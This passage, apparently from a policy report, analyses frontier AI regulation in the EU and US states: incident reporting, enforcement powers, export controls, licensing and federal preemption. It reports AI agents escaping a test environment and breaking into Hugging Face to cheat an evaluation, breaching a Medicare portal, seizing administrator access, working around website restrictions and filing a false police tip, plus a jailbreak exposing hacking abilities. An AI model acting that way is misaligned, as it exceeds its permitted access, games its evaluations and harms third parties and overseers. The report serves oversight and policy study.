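Illinois will have similar protections, including the anonymous channel, according to Latham & Watkins. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees there will have to rely on general employment law. In the EU, the Code requires whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Article 87 of the AI Act also applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations, and the directive protects contractors as well as employees.

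### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure to cheat on the evaluation. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the break-in the week before and that its flagship model, Sol, was among those involved.

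OpenAI also told the AI Office about the incident, according to Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026). The article concludes that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but future ones may not be. The reporting duty already applied in July, although the Commission could not yet enforce it. As a signatory of the Code, OpenAI had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its models were involved. This deadline comes from the Code, although BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as part of the Act. A company that has not signed the Code must still report serious incidents without undue delay, but it has more room to argue that a break-in without lasting damage was not a serious incident.

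Sol's involvement made it easier to argue that OpenAI had to report the incident, because OpenAI had released Sol to the public that month. But according to OpenAI's technical report, which Andrš quotes, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". If that model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that no model on the EU market was involved and that it had no duty to report.

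It is less clear whether California's rules applied. There were no known injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so only the fourth event could fit. The models got past OpenAI's controls, and the exception for tests probably didn't apply, since OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not deception. But a lawyer could dispute whether breaking out of a test environment is a "deceptive technique" against the developer, and whether it showed materially increased catastrophic risk. If the incident did qualify, OpenAI had 15 days to report it. Such reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

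New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. Even if they had been, their 72-hour reporting deadlines would have applied only if the incident met their definition, which is the same as California's.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

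Australia has no frontier AI law, so no such law required OpenAI to report the breach to the Australian government. The breach probably fell outside California's definition because its effects were minor, far short of death, injury or a billion-dollar loss. The Code's five-day deadline could have applied if the breach was serious enough, but OpenAI would then have had to report to the AI Office in Brussels.

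The EU and state rules on AI incidents don't require developers to tell the victim. Data breach laws often fill this gap, but they usually place the duty on the organization that holds the data, which can't warn anyone about a breach it hasn't noticed. A rule requiring developers to promptly notify any organization whose systems their models enter without permission would have covered both Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. It would also be easier to apply than a test based on catastrophic risk, because the developer would only have to establish whose system the model had entered.

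### Anthropic's October report

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

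In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The false tip was probably not a reportable incident anywhere. It caused no serious harm of the kind the EU lists, and California's definition would require deception of Anthropic, not of the police. Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it may not count as a frontier model. California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. The cases in which Claude got around restrictions are closer to California's fourth event, but a developer could reasonably conclude that they did not materially increase catastrophic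 risk.

The case also shows why a short deadline achieves little without good monitoring. Suppose a developer takes 60 days to notice an incident. New York would receive the report by day 63 under its 72-hour deadline, and California by day 75 under its 15-day deadline. If the developer reviewed its records every week, California would receive the report by day 22 at the latest, 53 days sooner. Adopting New York's deadline instead would bring California's report forward by only 12 days.

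### How much should companies have to report?

The argument for a narrow definition is that officials can handle only a limited number of reports. Developers run huge numbers of automated tasks, and an agent that ignores an instruction is usually a nuisance rather than a danger. When the EU gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff, according to Stan. It could easily miss an important report among thousands of trivial ones. Companies might also investigate less thoroughly if they had to send everything they found to a regulator.

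These are good reasons to sort reports by urgency, but not to wait for injuries before requiring them. California's legislature wrote in its findings that incident reports should keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", but three of the four events in the law involve harm that has already happened. Ziosi and colleagues write that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, among other improvements. They treat how to sort that information as one of the main choices in implementing the law.

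A workable compromise would keep the fast deadlines for serious harm, break-ins and stolen weights, and collect reports of near misses in batches. Large developers already send California summaries about internal use every three months, so including a list of cases in which a model got around its restrictions would take little extra work. New York may be able to make this change first, because its AI office can consider additional reporting requirements without a new law.

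California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymized, combined information about incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. A low count would be weak evidence that 2026 was safe, because OpenAI and Anthropic may not have had to report any of these three cases to the state.

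## Inspections, fines and orders to withdraw a model

The EU can inspect a frontier model, fine its provider and order the model off the market. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had done any of these. The US government had no frontier AI law, but it had already used export controls to force two models offline.

### The AI Office's powers, step by step

The AI Act gives the European Commission four main powers over general-purpose models, and the AI Office largely exercises them on the Commission's behalf. All four have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet.

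The office would normally start by requesting information. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation a provider must keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must explain the purpose of the request and set a deadline. Before sending a request, the office may open a "structured dialogue", in which officials and the provider discuss the model and its safeguards.

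If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The provider must give access through a programming interface or other technical means, which can include source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. The article doesn't specify whether the provider must supply a version without safeguards, which testers need to measure a model's full abilities.

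Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A restriction might limit the model to approved customers, while a withdrawal would stop new supply. A recall would also cover copies that customers already have, which is realistic for a closed model but not for open weights. The provider can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

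Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking its duties, giving misleading answers, refusing access or disobeying an order under Article 93. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that refusing an information request is enough for a fine, so a provider with a weak test to hide can still be penalised for staying silent. The Commission must hear the provider's side before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

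The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model without taking all these steps first. The structured dialogue is optional, and the provider's right to a hearing before the order doesn't apply in urgent cases. If a model began breaking into hospital computer systems, for example, the Commission could quickly order its withdrawal.

### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in the week of August 24, when it asked AI developers to detail their safety practices. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, didn't name the companies but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission left out other providers because it had already been in close contact with them.

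The safety questions covered four subjects:

- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI system can steal a model;
- how much access they give to external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

These questions apply to the summer's incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in. They concern how companies work, not whether a particular model is too dangerous to sell.

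The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv.

No result was public by early December. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, wrote on December 2 that the requests show the office expects companies to have their documents ready. That is useful guidance for companies, but the requests are not yet evidence that the office can find and correct a violation.

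The office's capacity is the main reason for doubt. According to Stan, its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, about a third of what the experts behind the Code's safety chapter had called for. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, which could help a small team decide where to look. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, wants the office to use its powers more actively. He complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, although OpenAI did notify the AI Office.

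### Penalties in the American states

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A large frontier developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident or not following its own safety framework.

New York's attorney general will enforce the RAISE Act from January 2027. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act. The first duties under Illinois's law also begin that month, so no company can have broken either law yet.

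Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue breaks its own safety framework once.

| Law | Maximum fine | Amount for this company | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion | 3% |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.002% |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million | 0.002% |

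The company takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine per violation, about every ten and a half minutes, and $1.5 billion, the EU's maximum fine, about every 11 days. California would have to prove 1,500 violations to reach the EU's maximum. SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations, so skipping the same promised test on five models might count as one violation or five.

The difference is somewhat smaller in practice. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so the fine for a single lapse would probably be far below 3%. A company that breaks its own framework does not automatically violate the AI Act, though the breach would be strong evidence against it if it relies on the Code to show compliance. Even so, a $1 million fine is too small to change a large developer's plans, and the bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably matter more.

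### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Nobody appears to have brought a case for penalties under SB 53 by early December 2026. California's main legal action against a frontier developer relies on older laws.

In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and in late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on November 16. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

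Bonta alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. He also alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment, and that it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it. In another incident, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own critical systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

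Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

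The older laws give the state some advantages over SB 53. Under them, a court can order a company to stop an unfair practice or remove a nuisance, while SB 53 provides only for fines. The unfair competition law's penalty is $2,500 per violation, but a court may count each misled customer separately. If OpenAI had misled a million Californians about its safeguards, the maximum penalty would in theory be $2.5 billion. The state also doesn't have to show that the break-in met SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

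A violation of SB 53 could still support a claim under the unfair competition law, which covers "unlawful" business practices, including violations of other statutes. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and SB 53 similarly requires developers to follow their published frameworks. His office is still monitoring developers' compliance with SB 53, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

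The dispute over evidence may prove as important as the penalties. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. California has to rely on general subpoena powers because SB 53, unlike Article 92 of the AI Act, gives no agency a right to inspect a model.

### How the United States stopped two models

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that, from that date, it needed a license to export or transfer its models Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

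The letter came after researchers reportedly found a jailbreak that gave users access to the models' full hacking abilities. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Amazon raised the problem with the government and that the administration believed Anthropic had not taken it seriously. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other models.

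The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. American customers lost access, as did allied governments that had been using the models for cyber defense.

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Three days later, Lutnick partly relaxed it. His second letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved organizations as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick wrote that the company had made significant progress and had committed to work with the government on standards for these models. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

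Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions. The department reportedly withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

The episode showed that the government can take a closed model off the market within a day. The department never published a standard, so the episode did not establish what a developer has to do to avoid a withdrawal. It is also unclear how Anthropic resolved the concerns about the jailbreak.

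### Was access to the models an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling a specific company that it needs a license for a certain kind of export. The department has often sent such letters to American chip companies about customers in China. Its letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in breadth, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

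Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, such as China and Russia. On this theory, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws is a controlled technology, and giving a foreigner access to it counts as an export.

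The argument depends on three steps, and lawyers have objected to all of them. One is that the model itself counts as technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, but the department didn't name any item for which these models were necessary. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

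Another step in the argument is that a customer's access counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be a "deemed export", but only if the technology is released. Fable's users send prompts and receive answers without seeing the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress is also considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the department lacks this power now.

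The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could distill the model by training its own on the answers, so access might transfer part of the technology. But in a similar case, the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The reply is also a weak justification for an order that covered every user, since very few users could distill a model.

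The remaining step extends a rule about certain countries' military intelligence agencies to all foreigners. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about those agencies. But requiring a license for every foreign person worldwide, whatever the use, has no precedent.

The theory is much stronger for weights than for chatbot access. Someone with the weights has the whole model, so giving the weights to a foreign engineer probably is a release. An order limited to the weights would therefore have had a stronger legal basis, but it would not have affected customers who used the jailbreak. Open weights would probably be exempt, because the export regulations don't cover software that is already widely available.

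Because the order was secret and the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out. Just Security suggested that the department could end the speculation by disclosing what threat it saw, what steps were needed to address it and whether other models had similar weaknesses. Mayer Brown proposed a public control that would apply to every developer and be based on the technical features of concern. Because the order lasted less than three weeks, the courts may never decide whether it was legal.

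### The case for approval before release

Under a licensing system, a company may not release a model until an authority approves it. China's filing system works this way for public chatbots, although it tests mainly for prohibited content. Western governments license aircraft and medicines but not frontier models.

Anthropic proposed such a system on June 10, two days before the government's letter. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the company's proposal as testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail. An aircraft maker must show that a new design meets published safety standards before it carries passengers, and the FAA can ground the design later if a defect appears.

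OpenAI had published a weaker proposal a week earlier. Under it, CAISI, the federal testing body, would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concludes that CAISI's capacity would limit the requirement's strength. If the agency were understaffed, companies could release models before their evaluations were finished, whereas a true licensing system would delay those releases.

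On December 4, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a draft bill called the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety testing before powerful systems are used or deployed, and would ban the most dangerous ones. The bill is not before Congress.

Part of the case for licensing is that fines have limits. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model two months early would earn a company $2 billion, and that the EU has an even chance of catching it and imposing the maximum fine of $1.5 billion. The expected fine is $750 million, so the company still gains from breaking the rules. A fine also can't cover the damage from a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Licensing would block the release before any harm occurred and require the developer to show that the model was safe, instead of requiring the regulator to show that it was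 dangerous.

The US government blocked two models in June 2026 without a licensing law, which is another argument for having one. A statute could at least set a published standard, a deadline for decisions and a right to appeal. The pending FRONTIER Act and California's AB 1 would move partly in this direction by allowing emergency orders against dangerous models, but they would not create a general requirement for approval.

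### Delay, concentration and abuse of power

Delay is the most obvious drawback of licensing. When Mythos 5 went offline, organizations that used it to find their own security flaws lost access too. A long review would likewise keep every new model from these organizations, while attackers could still use unlicensed or stolen ones.

Review times would depend on how many models needed a license. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States. If each released six models a year, and each review occupied 12 testers for 20 business days, the work would require about 33 full-time staff, which a national agency could manage. If the rules covered 100 new models a year, it would require about 109, and good testers are scarce. Licensing is therefore much easier to defend for a handful of the strongest models than for every model above a fixed compute threshold.

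The limits of testing science are a more serious problem than staff numbers. The FAA can apply detailed standards because engineers understand how wings and engines fail. Nobody has comparable standards for loss of control, and a model that performs badly or behaves well in a test may act differently elsewhere. A regulator could end up approving dangerous models, or blocking safe ones because their developers can't prove the danger is absent. Khan argues that much of OpenAI's plan relies on evaluation methods and trained assessors that don't yet exist, so Congress could cancel the state laws years before a federal system was ready to replace them.

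Licensing might also strengthen the largest companies. Khan compares required audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. OpenAI or Google could easily afford these, while a new competitor might run out of money during the review. Mowshowitz rejects a similar objection to California's new bills, arguing that they put the biggest companies at a disadvantage because they restrict only the frontier laboratories. This argument holds for a startup well below the threshold but not for one about to cross it. Basing fees on revenue would reduce the problem.

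Large developers may gain influence over the regulator as well. An agency that constantly updates its standards will need technical advice, and the companies it regulates know the most. In aviation, for example, the FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes then killed 346 people. To limit this influence, Khan proposes that regulators consult the public and give reasons for each change. She also suggests that because there are so few frontier laboratories, government staff might assess models faster and more independently than private firms.

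Officials could also use licenses to reward friends and punish critics. Lutnick's power to add or remove approved users at any time, without published criteria, shows how this could happen. Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that he had that power without any licensing law, and that a statute would restrain him. But export controls require some connection to foreign users, while a general licensing power would apply to every release. A law could limit the risk by requiring written reasons, quick court review and the same test for every company. The strength of those protections would depend on whether judges were willing to question national security claims.

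### SB 27 and limits on the pace of development

A license controls when a company may release a model, but much of the danger could arise earlier, while the company uses its models to build stronger ones. California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, targets this stage. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 7, 2026, with Attorney General Bonta among its sponsors.

A California bill would require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. The bill would also cap the computing power that companies use to build more capable systems. California's Office of Emergency Services could adjust the limits, require a minimum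 share of computing power for reducing risks, and delay or restrict a company's internal use of models that automate AI research. The office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the office would adjust the caps every quarter.

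Supporters argue that competition keeps companies from slowing down on their own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, said that companies largely skip basic safety practices because none can risk falling behind. Limiting all the leading companies at once would ease that pressure. Mowshowitz supports the bill but says he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, because he would have worried that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks AI systems could be improving themselves in less than a year.

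A cap on the share of compute used for research may not slow research much. Suppose a laboratory has a million chips and uses 600,000 for research. A 50% cap would cut that to 500,000. If the laboratory bought another 400,000 chips to serve customers, the cap would allow 700,000 for research, more than it used before the law. The same cap would allow a rival with 200,000 chips only 100,000 for research, so the rule would favor whichever company had the most customers. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon likes other parts of the bill but worries about this kind of cap.

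The bill provides for other tools, including possible limits on how fast capabilities may advance. Such limits would address the problem more directly, but officials would need a reliable way to measure capability. Developers would have a strong reason to make their models score low on that measure. Companies could also move research to other states or countries, and foreign competitors would not face the limits. If legislators pass the bill in 2027 without an urgency clause, it would normally take effect in January 2028, well after the date by which Mowshowitz fears it will be needed.

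## One model under several regimes

Suppose two hypothetical models are released in March 2027, when the laws in place in December 2026 still apply. Model A is closed. A US company with $2 billion in annual revenue trained it with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and sells access everywhere except mainland China. Training Model B took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese company with $100 million in revenue publishes its weights on an international hosting site and runs a chatbot based on it in China.

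| Rules | Model A: before release | Model B: before release | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks | Same, unless the company rebuts the presumption of systemic risk | The Commission, though it cannot retrieve B's weights |
| California | Publish a safety framework and a summary of risk assessments | Nothing | Nobody under SB 53; a court might under older laws |
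| New York | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement and a fee | Nothing | The state can bar A only if its developer has not filed or paid |
| US federal framework | Optional government access for up to 30 days | Nothing; the framework reportedly leaves out open models | Nobody under the framework; the Commerce Department has used export controls against closed models |
| United Kingdom | Optional testing by the AI Security Institute | Nothing; the institute can test the weights once they are public | Nobody |
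| China | Nothing, because the company offers no service there | A security assessment and filing for the chatbot, but not for the weights alone | Internet regulators, by refusing to accept the chatbot's filing |
| South Korea | Assess and reduce risks, if A also meets the criteria other than compute | Nothing | The ministry, by ordering the company to stop a violation |

The EU is the only one of the seven that gives both models the same legal status. B's open license does not exempt it, because the exemption for open models does not apply to models with systemic risk. Since both companies are based outside the EU, Article 54 of the AI Act also requires each to appoint an EU representative before release.

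The maximum EU fine for A's developer would be $60 million, or 3% of its revenue. For B's developer, 3% is only $3 million, so the alternative maximum of €15 million applies, which is more than 15% of its revenue. But the Commission might struggle to collect that fine, because B's developer has no staff or assets in Europe.

### Where B escapes

No binding rule outside the EU requires B's developer to check whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Chinese officials would test the chatbot mainly for prohibited content, and the company could publish the weights without their approval.

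Even the EU's rules leave B's developer some options. It could try to show that B is well behind the most advanced models. It could also write a license that clearly excludes the EU. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that then built B into a product for the EU market would count as the model's provider, so a small software firm could end up responsible for testing a model it did not train. B's developer could also ignore the rules, which is a realistic possibility because few Chinese providers had published even the required training summary by August 2026.

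The US federal framework depends on developers wanting to cooperate. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models. US officials have considered other tools, including trade restrictions on Chinese developers and an official warning against using their models. Another idea was to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

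The hosting rule looks the most practical of these, because American cloud companies have assets and customers to lose. It would not affect someone who ran B on their own machines. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the best Chinese models and the best open models are largely the same, so it would also be hard to restrict Chinese models without restricting open ones.

### Where A does the same work twice

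Model A's developer has to describe its approach to risk for the EU, California and New York, and from 2028 for Illinois. If the model meets all the Korean criteria, the developer must also send the results of its risk management to South Korea's science ministry. Most of this work overlaps. A framework that satisfied the EU's Code of Practice would contain nearly everything the states ask for, since the Code covers more risks and sets standards for testing. OpenAI already uses one document for both California's law and the Code.

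The developer still needs different versions of its report, because the AI Office receives a confidential one with test results and samples, while the states require public summaries. The company might also give model A to American and British government testers, both of whom would test it for hacking abilities. The law firm Pillsbury advises developers to keep clear records of their evaluations and release decisions, which they could use for several of these purposes.

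Incident reports are harder to combine. Suppose that on March 1, A's developer discovers that thieves have stolen the model's weights and used them in an attack that injured someone. If it has signed the Code, it has to report to four governments on three different dates:

- **March 4:** New York and Illinois, under their 72-hour deadlines
- **March 6:** the EU, under the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches
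- **March 16:** California, under its 15-day deadline

If nobody had been hurt, only the EU report would clearly be due.

By the earlier rough estimate, one round of testing under the Code takes about $1 million in labor. Four separate rounds would cost about $4 million, which seems modest at 0.2% of the developer's revenue. Delay is probably the greater concern. If American, British and private testers each took a month and worked one after another, they would delay the release by three months. They could avoid most of that delay by working in parallel. Repeated testing may also be useful, because a second team may find something the first one missed.

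### Recognition and shared tests

The state laws include an option to accept an equally strict federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own. In the example above, a single federal report could then replace the reports to California, New York and Illinois. But no suitable federal rule exists yet, and the option does not cover safety frameworks or transparency reports. A developer can mention international standards in its framework, but following them does not excuse it from state requirements.

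Governments have made more progress on test methods than on legal recognition. In November 2024, the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, South Korea and six other members founded a network of AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founding member. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1.

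Common methods make results easier to compare, but they don't require a regulator to accept another country's tests. The AI Office could consider a British evaluation of A and still demand its own. Secrecy is another obstacle, because the American cyber benchmark is classified and the US testing center has stopped publishing its research.

The network could be more useful for B, though only after release. Any member can then download the weights, run the agreed tests and publish the results without the developer's permission. The Commission could use those results to decide whether B really is behind the frontier.

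### The Paris Call

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. They promised a common framework, based on existing frameworks, for evaluating frontier models. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include test methods and results. If they do this, A's developer could give several governments the same set of results.

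The list of signers changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and says others can still join. The Dutch government's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

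South Korea and the European Commission are not on either list, though three EU countries are. Of the governments in the table, only Britain's has signed, and it has no frontier law to align with the others. No Chinese developer has signed, so the Call does not address B.

The Call's wording is also cautious. Developers commit to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models, but promise no particular measure against it. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had gone further in September, calling for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. The softer language may have been necessary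 to get companies to sign.

The Call's most specific promise is that developers will have mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. These mechanisms would be useful for A but can't work for copies of B on other people's machines.

### Federal override of state law

The federal government could reduce A's duties more directly by preempting, or overriding, the state laws. The administration and members of Congress have tried four versions of preemption in a year.

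| Proposal | State rules it would block | Effect on the existing frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | None by itself | They stay in force unless a court strikes them down |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rules specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Duties that apply before release would probably lapse |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules for frontier developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | The sponsors intend to displace them |
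| Updated FRONTIER Act summary, November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones | More protective rules would survive |

The December order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws. It also denied part of a federal broadband fund to any state whose AI rules count as "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an order alone cannot eliminate them, because the administration needs an act of Congress or a court ruling that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

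In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which existing federal law would override some state AI rules to the extent they conflict with it. EPIC disputes this theory too.

Federal pressure may have influenced state legislation even without a ruling. In May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's AI discrimination law, the state replaced it with a weaker one. In Utah, a frontier AI bill died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor later unseated a state senator despite the White House's opposition to his bill.

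The June draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state rules "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that "development" meant anything a developer did before deployment, and concludes that the draft could override the California, New York and Illinois laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that it would not override them. DLA Piper's reading seems stronger, because a duty to assess a model before release regulates what the developer does before deployment. State rules on incidents after release might have survived.

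The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced in July, dropped the general bar on development rules. Its clause covers only "new substantive obligations" in the three areas in the table, and it preserves state rules on AI use and child protection. The Office of Rep. Trahan names the three state frontier laws as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws already in force.

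### The arguments for and against override

The case for one federal law is that the danger is national. A model that helps someone attack a power grid threatens people in every state, and states lack the federal government's intelligence agencies and classified test facilities. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," Obernolte and Trahan wrote in an article that DLA Piper quotes. Supporters also want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

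The current state laws are similar enough that A's developer doesn't face much of a patchwork, but future laws could create one. California's pending AB 1 would place state evaluators inside large developers. If five states did the same, A's developer might have five teams of evaluators in its offices, all with access to sensitive information that could leak.

Opponents reply that the states have passed laws while Congress has not. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress blocked state rules before a federal regulator was ready, developers could spend years with little supervision. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

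With a single federal law, any omission also applies nationwide. The June draft protected employees and contractors who reported violations. But the FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of its rules, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI regulation. California's protections might survive because the bill's clause does not mention them, but most states have nothing similar.

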